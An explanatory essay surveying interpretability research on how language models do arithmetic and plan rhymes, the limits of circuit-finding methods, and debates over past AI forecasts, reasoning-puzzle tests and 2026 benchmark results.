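The models use dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. To add 36 and 59 on the ten-mark dial, start with their positions, which are 216° and 324° after several full turns each. These add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, the mark for 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the hundred-mark dial, 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the mark for 95. That dial would be enough if the network's representations were exact, but they are noisy and neighbouring marks are only 3.6° apart. The coarser dials help determine which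 mark is right.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then replaced the model's activity for that number. At the best layer, inserting the real activity for the original number raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 points. Inserting only the original number's position on the helix raised it by 7.21, and inserting a standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13. For multiplying by 1.5, however, the helix did worse than that summary, so the helix doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about numbers.

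"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces how GPT-J adds two numbers, which it represents as positions on a helix. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix position for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the operation that does the adding by combining the two positions. Machamer, Darden and Craver called an account with this kind of gap a mechanism sketch.

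In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models add by combining many small rules that single neurons carry out, rather than by a robust algorithm or from memory. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the scores of numbers in the nineties, another those of numbers ending in 5 and a third those of odd numbers, so all three would raise the score of 95.

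Researchers sorted 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into rules of this kind. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, which was more than on other problems. But the researchers chose the categories and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60 percent, so many neurons follow their rules only loosely.

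The remaining account is the one Claude gave when asked how it had got 95. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two pathways as before, and no carrying. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately. The training text therefore explains Claude's description of its method better than it explains how Claude did the sum.

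People have similar limits. As Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody notices the elaborate patterns of brain activity that track their location. A model that writes out the carried digits before it answers is different, because those digits can affect the result.

### What the accounts predict for a new sum

All five accounts predict the right answer to an ordinary sum. They differ more in the mistakes they predict. The predictions below are for 47 + 38 = 85, which involves carrying on paper, and 42 + 37 = 79, which doesn't. They follow from the accounts, though the researchers did not make them for these sums.

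| Account | Likely error for 47 + 38 | Likely error for 42 + 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | A number common in similar text | A number common in similar text |
| Claude's own description | 75, from a forgotten carry | Nothing to forget, so no reason to expect 69 |
| Rough size and last digit | 75 or 95 | 69 or 89 |
| Dials | 75 or 95 | 69 or 89 |
| Many small rules | A number that fits most of the rules | A number that fits most of the rules |

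GPT-J is useful here because it got 19.5 percent of the 10,000 sums wrong, while Llama 3.1 8B missed only 2 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 46 percent of GPT-J's wrong answers were ten too low and 28 percent were ten too high. A failure to carry doesn't seem to explain the low answers, because they were no more common when the final digits added up to ten or more. The errors seem to arise when the later layers read the result, since those layers also give high scores to numbers ten above and ten below it.

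This is evidence against a carrying procedure in GPT-J, but it doesn't test Claude's claim about itself. The training-text account did not predict errors of exactly ten. The account based on small rules could accommodate them if the rules for last digits are more reliable than those for size, but that would have been hard to predict. Nikankin and colleagues tested one natural prediction, that models fail when too few rules apply, and found that it was false. More of the relevant neurons applied to the problems that the model got wrong, but they gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

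Some mistakes need a different explanation. Lin distinguishes the probabilities a model has learned from the outputs that software draws from them. If a model gives the correct answer, 85, a probability of 0.9 and the software samples from all possible answers, the user will get a wrong answer one time in ten, even though the model ranked 85 first.

All three internal accounts also cover a limited range of numbers, whereas the method taught in schools works for numbers of any length. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied numbers that the models read as single tokens, and GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. Models that read each digit as a separate token must also combine the digits.

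### Where the accounts compete

The accounts of Claude and GPT-J describe different models, so both could be true. They are also alike at Marr's algorithmic level. In both accounts, the model adds without carrying digits. Claude's last-digit pathway has the same role as GPT-J's ten-mark dial, and its rough estimate has the same role as GPT-J's hundred-mark dial and straight line.

The dials and the small rules are harder to reconcile, because both sets of researchers studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of the difference may come from how closely they looked. A neuron that takes its input from the ten-mark dial responds to sums with a particular last digit, and one that takes its input from the hundred-mark dial responds to a range of sums. Examined one at a time, these neurons look like separate rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas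 based on the dials, and the formulas gave about 75 percent of the performance that the real inputs gave.

The two accounts still differ on organisation, which Machamer, Darden and Craver considered essential to a mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules whose effects add up, whereas the dial account describes stages that build a result and then read it. Researchers could help decide between them by turning the ten-mark dial forward by one mark. If the dial account is right, the last digit of every answer should go up by one, with 9 becoming 0. A collection of unrelated rules gives no reason to expect such a uniform change.

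The training-text account explains why a network that learned from text can add at all, and the other accounts explain how it adds, so they don't compete. Someone who wants to know where the ability came from can call the model a next-token predictor without understating anything. But that description doesn't help an engineer correct GPT-J's errors of ten, which requires knowing that they probably arise after layer 18.

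Some descriptions are still better than others. "It just produced a probable continuation" is as true of the answer 85 as of 95. It identifies neither the problem nor the mechanism, and it predicts answers less well than the simple assumption that the model can add. McCoy and colleagues' version of the statistical account does better on most of these counts because it specifies which answers should be harder and why. "It really understands arithmetic" has much the same weaknesses as the first phrase, unless the speaker also explains what understanding would change. Claude's statement that it carried the 1 was at least specific enough for researchers to check, and they found it was false.

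## How far interpretability findings can be trusted

Kantamneni and Tegmark found the circular representations of numbers that GPT-J uses to add, but not the operation that combines them. Researchers studying a much smaller network have found both. Their account is probably the most complete explanation of any trained transformer, which makes it a useful standard for judging claims about larger models.

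### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, as hours do after 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

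The network had learned to place each number on several circles and add the angles. Its score for each possible answer c was close to this formula:

score of c ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here a and b are the inputs, k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and αₖ is the weight of each term. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer. If all the weights are 1, the right answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 5. A single term would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. With k = 14 alone, 29 scores 0.998 and 37 scores 1, but with all five terms 29 scores only 1.4 and 37 scores 5.

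The formula had only five adjustable weights, yet it accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores. Nanda and colleagues then tested the formula by changing the network. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, and accuracy stayed the same. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and it fell by 70 percent when they kept only those five, so the rest of the activity had been adding error.

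The account also explained why the network's accuracy on new pairs jumped so late. The network began to build its method after about 1,400 passes, long before the jump. Accuracy jumped only when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers. But the analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with one task, and it could not predict when the jump would come.

### Clocks and pizzas

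Similar networks can solve the same problem in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They called the method of adding angles "Clock", which requires the network to multiply the coordinates of the two inputs. Some networks instead used a method the researchers called "Pizza", which takes the midpoint between the two inputs and works out which line through the centre that midpoint lies on.

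On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and all their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness, with w = 2πk / 59:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

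The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, because two numbers opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. When they isolated one circle in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in its scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75 percent. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have taken that as decent support for the wrong explanation.

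Networks that relied heavily on attention tended to use the Clock, because attention can multiply, and others tended to use the Pizza, but many used neither. Of the networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 percent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers arranged their numbers in near-perfect circles. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other methods unexplained.

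*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together single out one. If so, whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes.

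### Tracing a rhyme through Claude

Nobody could examine a commercial model neuron by neuron, and most of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues instead used a method called circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

Researchers first train a second network to imitate the layers of neurons in the original model. The second network has far more units than those layers, 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is trained to use only a few at a time. As a result, a unit often responds to something people can name, such as the word "rabbit". These units are called features, and the original model with the second network in place of its neurons is called the replacement model.

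Next, they choose a prompt and draw a graph of how the features influence one another. They hold the attention shares fixed and add a correction for whatever the replacement model gets wrong on that prompt. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

influence = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

Researchers simplify the graph of connections between features by removing those that hardly affect the answer and grouping related features by hand. The graph is still only a hypothesis about Claude, because it is built from a replacement model that may reach the same answer by a different route. To test it, they suppress or add a feature's pattern in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

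Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the first word of the new line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme in advance rather than looking for one at the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude ended the line with "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it ended the line with "green". Across 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the inserted word about 70 percent of the time.

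People often assume that a next-token predictor can't prepare for words beyond the next one, and this experiment counts against that.

Later studies looked for the same ability to plan rhymes in other models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) sets a useful standard by distinguishing places in a network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from those where swapping in activity from another couplet changes the rhyme.

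*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger Qwen-3 models switch to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. That result is more impressive given that even the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only 60 percent of the time without intervention.

A poet who has a rhyme in mind also chooses words that lead up to it. To test whether the models do this, the researchers steered them toward a new rhyme for part of a line, then stopped steering and let them finish. The models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60 percent of cases, so the words already written had done little to prepare for the new one. That figure is somewhat inflated, since the test included only couplets that the models had originally rhymed successfully.

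*What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of planning even in the smallest models it examined, though the signs were weaker there. Models that rhymed better also scored higher on its measures of planning, including how early in the line the planned rhyme began to affect word choice. Claude is therefore not the only model that plans rhymes, but how far ahead a model plans seems to vary.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The method holds attention fixed, so it doesn't explain why attention heads attend to the tokens they do. On a smaller test model, the replacement model without corrections predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The rhyme experiment is good evidence of what Claude can do, but it doesn't show that most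 of Claude's behaviour has an equally tidy explanation.

### Eighty-five circuits for one task

Even when a circuit fits a network's behaviour perfectly, other circuits may fit it just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

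Interpretability researchers often look for a part of a network that does a task by itself, then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of their network that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each part could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for it. XOR, for example, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other matched the network perfectly under intervention, including matches for each algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow these to one.

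The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations the circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000.

But XOR is an unusually easy target. It has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, whereas a circuit for addition modulo 113 has to handle 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues also had to match the network's scores and weights as well as its answers. The XOR study's results support this objection, since networks that learned several logic gates at once allowed fewer explanations. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models should show why.

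They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network could take the same view. That view is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether the network computes "A or B, but not both".

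The discovery of many circuits does little to weaken the claim about "rabbit", because that claim requires only that a state at the line break affects the rhyme. Many different circuits could contain such a state.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Researchers often judge features by how easily people or language models can describe them. They commonly find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activity using only a few units at a time from a very large set. A language model then describes each feature based on texts that activate it. Researchers score each description by how well a language model can use it to identify which words in other texts activate the feature.

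In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on untrained transformers with random weights. They used versions of the Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The random networks often received scores similar to those of the trained ones, especially among the larger models.

A further control suggests why. When the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance. In an ordinary random network, each word keeps the same embedding, and the layers pass on traces of that embedding. For example, one feature in an untrained network responded to the word "trainers". The feature is easy to describe, but it only reflects which word the network received.

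Heap and colleagues also measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but this did not happen in the random networks. The researchers argue that a high score is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has found learned concepts, and they recommend random networks as a routine control. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders fail to find such concepts in trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests whether the method beats random baselines.

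By this standard, the label on Claude's "rabbit" feature proves very little. The change in the poem is much better evidence, because an untrained network doesn't write rhyming couplets, so it has no rhymes that a feature could change.

### When the map does the work

Interventions can mislead too, if researchers have enough freedom in choosing what to change. In one task, a network is given the text "Ann and Bea went to the shop, and Bea gave a pen to" and should continue with "Ann". An algorithm for this task might have a variable for the name that occurs twice. Researchers can test whether a network has such a variable by copying activity from one run to another, as Wu and colleagues did with short programs.

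To test whether a network matches an algorithm, researchers need a map that picks out which part of the network's activity to copy. Most use only linear maps, which combine activity by weighted sums, but the definition of a successful match doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network perfectly to any algorithm if they place no restriction on the map.

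Roughly, this is possible because each input usually produces a different pattern of activity. A flexible enough map can identify the input from its pattern, work out what the algorithm would do, and supply a new pattern that leads to the required answer. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. In experiments on the task with two names, Sutter and colleagues got a perfect score on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task.

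Linear maps avoid this result, and many of the best findings use them. The later work on Othello-GPT changed a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers, and the equation for GPT-OSS used a linear map with a fixed form. But networks don't have to store everything linearly, so researchers who allow only linear maps may miss real mechanisms. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

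The data suggest a partial remedy. As the language models trained, simpler maps became enough for a perfect score. A researcher could therefore give a trained network and a random one maps of the same complexity and compare their scores. A perfect score would mean little if both networks reached it, but a large gap would show that training had made a difference.

An intervention can also mislead by activating dormant pathways, which the network doesn't normally use. Critics argued in 2023 that one popular method can do this. According to Méloux and colleagues, its defenders replied that the explanations still let people predict and control the network. The defenders make a good case that the explanations are useful, but in doing so they concede that an intervention can work without revealing how the network usually produces its answer.

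### A "global workspace" in Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made a much broader claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from a neuroscience theory, which holds that most brain processing is automatic but a small part becomes available to many other processes at once, so that a person can report it and reason with it.

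Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that this identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize". The researchers named the resulting set of representations the J-space. It lies in a band of intermediate layers, according to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

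Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost what the company calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". If that result holds up, it suggests that Claude's output does not all come from one uniform process. But damage to almost any important part of a network may affect the hardest tasks first, so interpreting the result requires comparing it with the effect of blocking other activity of similar importance.

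The name "global workspace" adds less than these measurements. The researchers list five functional properties of a workspace and argue that the J-space has all of them. But they chose the representations for their effect on words, so Claude's ability to report them is not surprising. The evidence of flexible use and the effects of blocking are more informative. The comparison with the brain may suggest new experiments, but it also brings in a theory of consciousness. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

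Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the study. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents their response as an independent perspective. But they discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and the study changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is closer to peer review than to a replication. The central experiments are on Claude, whose weights Anthropic has not published, so outsiders would have to repeat them on open models.

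### Judging a method by its use

Some researchers now judge an interpretation less by whether it is true than by whether it helps with a practical task. In 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and it gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Later that year the team announced a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers pick a measurable goal, try simple methods first and test whether a more elaborate one does better.

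Testing interpretability methods on practical tasks gives researchers a check that doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation feels. If a set of features detects harmful requests less well than a simple probe, it has failed at that task, however appealing the features look. But success at a task may explain very little about the model, since a probe can detect a harmful request without showing what determines whether the model refuses it.

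### Which claims against "mere statistics" survive

The network that adds modulo 113 is the clearest counterexample to the claim that networks can only store and recombine their training examples. It learned a method that works for thousands of pairs that were not in its training data. The evidence for that method includes the network's weights, its scores and the effects of deliberately changing the network.

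In larger models, the findings that best withstand criticism are about particular internal states. When researchers changed Othello-GPT's record of the board and Claude's "rabbit" feature, each system's behavior changed in the specific way the researchers had predicted. These results are evidence against the claim that such systems use only surface patterns of words, even if other circuits could also explain the behavior or some features are mislabeled.

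Claims that a model uses a complete algorithm need more support. An account of how Claude adds, for example, is only one explanation that fits the evidence until someone tests it against rivals, as Zhong and colleagues tested the Pizza algorithm against the Clock algorithm. Readable features alone are not evidence that a model has learned concepts, and a perfect match under an unrestricted map is not evidence of an algorithm, because researchers can get both from random networks.

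Someone who thinks that text statistics explain most of what Claude does can accept these findings and still point to the three-quarters of prompts for which circuit tracing gave no satisfying account. But a failed trace doesn't show whether Claude used a large collection of statistical shortcuts or orderly mechanisms that the method can't detect, such as those that determine where its attention heads attend.

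## What each description led people to expect, and what happened

Forecasts that name a task or a date are easier for most people to check than claims about a model's circuits. People on every side of the dispute over modern AI have made such forecasts, and many can now be compared with what happened. A failed forecast is evidence against a description only if the forecast followed from that description, and forecasters often added an assumption.

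### Sums, bears and a moving table

Bender and Koller, who used the octopus story to argue that text alone cannot teach meaning, also ran two small tests on GPT-2. In the first, GPT-2 continued a story in which a man called Robinson, armed only with sticks, shouts that a bear is chasing him and asks a survivalist for help. In one continuation, the survivalist tells him to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, he is told to hold the sticks over his head, which will stop his heart and his fear.

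The second test was to complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-2's answers included "seven" and "six". Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that has learned only to predict text.

The arithmetic prediction failed almost at once. In May 2020, weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in a test after seeing a few examples. GPT-3 was then a pure language model by their definition. So is GPT-J, which correctly answers about four in five addition problems with numbers below 100.

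Bender and Koller's argument about meaning did not imply this prediction. The web contains many correct sums, and a network could learn to complete them without connecting the word "three" to three objects. Bender and Koller added the assumption that correct answers require that connection. They also attributed GPT-2's bad advice about bears to its not knowing what the words meant. Anyone who treats wrong answers as evidence that a model doesn't know what words mean must also treat right answers as some evidence that it does.

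Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but this is a weaker test of the 2020 argument, in which the octopus had read only the messages of two islanders. The chatbots have had post-training, many have also learned from images, and the web contains a lot of advice about bears.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave another example in a podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it that way. About a year later, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. The models had learned from text, as he said, but text contains more than he assumed. Writers seldom state the rule about tables, but they often describe trays, carts and ships whose contents travel with them. His wider claim that language models won't reach human-level intelligence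 doesn't depend on this example.

In a March 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, "The False Promise of ChatGPT", Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull suggested that a machine learning program might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as saying that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. Readers who typed the sentence into ChatGPT reported that it gave the correct reading, that nobody can reason with John. A system that relied on crude analogies between word sequences would be expected to make the mistake, but a system that learns from the statistics of text need not, because people use sentences like this one in contexts that make the meaning clear.

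The essay also claimed that humanly impossible languages are as easy for such programs to learn as possible ones. Pinker and Prince had similarly objected that the past-tense network could learn to reverse every word. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the essay's claim in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. In some versions they shuffled the words, and in one they put the marker for a verb's number exactly four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. That is evidence against the claim, though it doesn't show that the same languages are hard for networks and for people.

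### Simon's twenty years and Hinton's five

Optimists have a poor record too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Nothing in the symbolic view supported either of Simon's dates. The physical symbol system hypothesis, which he and Newell stated later, is consistent with an intelligent symbol system taking twenty years to build or two hundred.

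Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In May 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016, and that they used AI in their work. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

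The connectionist view supported part of Hinton's forecast, since networks have learned to find many abnormalities in scans. But he also assumed that reading scans is nearly all of a radiologist's job. Radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients and take responsibility for a diagnosis too.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which many people treated as settling the whole debate. They tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on puzzles. They chose puzzles because they could make them harder one step at a time without changing the rules, and a program could check every move.

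The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks.

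On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Telling them the solution method didn't help.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics of AI took the results as proof that the models were only stochastic parrots. Defenders replied that the experiment was flawed. The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Lawsen, who credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

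Lawsen's most serious objection was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked every model wrong on those puzzles. He also argued that models might run out of room to write long solutions, or stop early to keep them short. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he admitted he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

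The table shows the effect of solution length, using Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a model gets each move wrong 1 percent of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
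| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

The main models could write at most 64,000 tokens, too few for a full list of moves for 15 disks. But as Lawsen acknowledged, most of the models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, when the list was still short. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Shortening the answer to save space doesn't explain an illegal move that early.

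The last column offers a better explanation of the sudden fall. A solver with a small, constant error rate will do well with five disks and very badly with ten. This would also explain why giving the model the solution method didn't help with Hanoi, since a model that already knows the method can still make mistakes carrying it out.

Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks when it always chose its most probable token. Random sampling is therefore an unlikely cause of the failure, but the most probable move can also be wrong.

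Small slips don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk problem but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web. This is the only place in the dispute where the statistical description offers a specific explanation, and it resembles the one McCoy and colleagues gave for GPT-4's trouble with unusual ciphers. The revised version of Shojaee and colleagues' paper drops the impossible puzzles, but it attributes the change to different "puzzle dynamics" at six pairs and doesn't plainly admit the mistake.

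### Later tests of the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model solved cases with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because a simple routine works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and nobody ever leaves their own agent. The model found four or five pairs with a boat for three much harder, since no such routine is available. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had argued.

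Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got language models through 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system made a separate request for every move and sampled answers until one was ahead of all the others by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the vote is right with probability:

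1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the chance of a perfect run over all 20 disks would be about 34 percent. A lead of four votes would raise it to about 99 percent.

This was a hybrid system, because the researchers defined the steps in advance and ordinary software tallied the votes. The result shows that models that would fail to write out a long list of moves can choose the next move very reliably, even if they are relatively small and have no special training in reasoning. It doesn't show that one model could do the task alone. *LEAD* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping to distinguish choosing the wrong move from recording the wrong position after a correct one.

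In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported that accuracy collapsed suddenly on nine puzzles. The models they tested included newer ones such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They reasoned that accuracy would decline gradually if models followed an algorithm, and abruptly if they relied on rules of thumb. Their own formula for long solutions undermines this test. In the Tower of Hanoi, each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a solver that follows the right algorithm but occasionally slips also fails abruptly.

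"The Illusion of Thinking" supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. The 2025 models it tested did not follow a known procedure as reliably as a computer program does, which counts against describing them as exact symbol systems. But few people could write out the 1,023 moves that solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, so such errors don't show that the models can't think.

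### What happened in 2026

Models improved sharply on tests designed to resist memorisation. In ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids of coloured squares and apply it to a new grid. AI systems scored below 10 percent at first. In February 2026 Google reported 77.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-3 tests solvers on small games that come without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people can solve all of them, while the best model scored 0.5 percent when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

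The difference came from the software around the model. The foundation obtained 62.7 percent with its standard set-up, which it uses to compare companies' models, and 99.9 percent with a set-up that includes OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. The lower figure is the better starting point for judging what the network can do, because the higher one applies to a larger system, as do Marcus's claims about Claude Code. Both scores are far above what the phrase "stochastic parrot" led many people to expect, though Bender now says the phrase was never a hypothesis.

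On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Many include proofs in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used. The Next Web reported that the manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. By the following day, nobody appeared to have published an independent verification of any of the manuscripts.

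A Lean proof removes most doubt about the reasoning, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. Mathematicians must also judge whether the result is new and worthwhile. If even a modest share of the manuscripts pass these checks, it will be hard to argue that language models only recombine sentences they have read. That still wouldn't show whether the model understands mathematics in Bender and Koller's sense.

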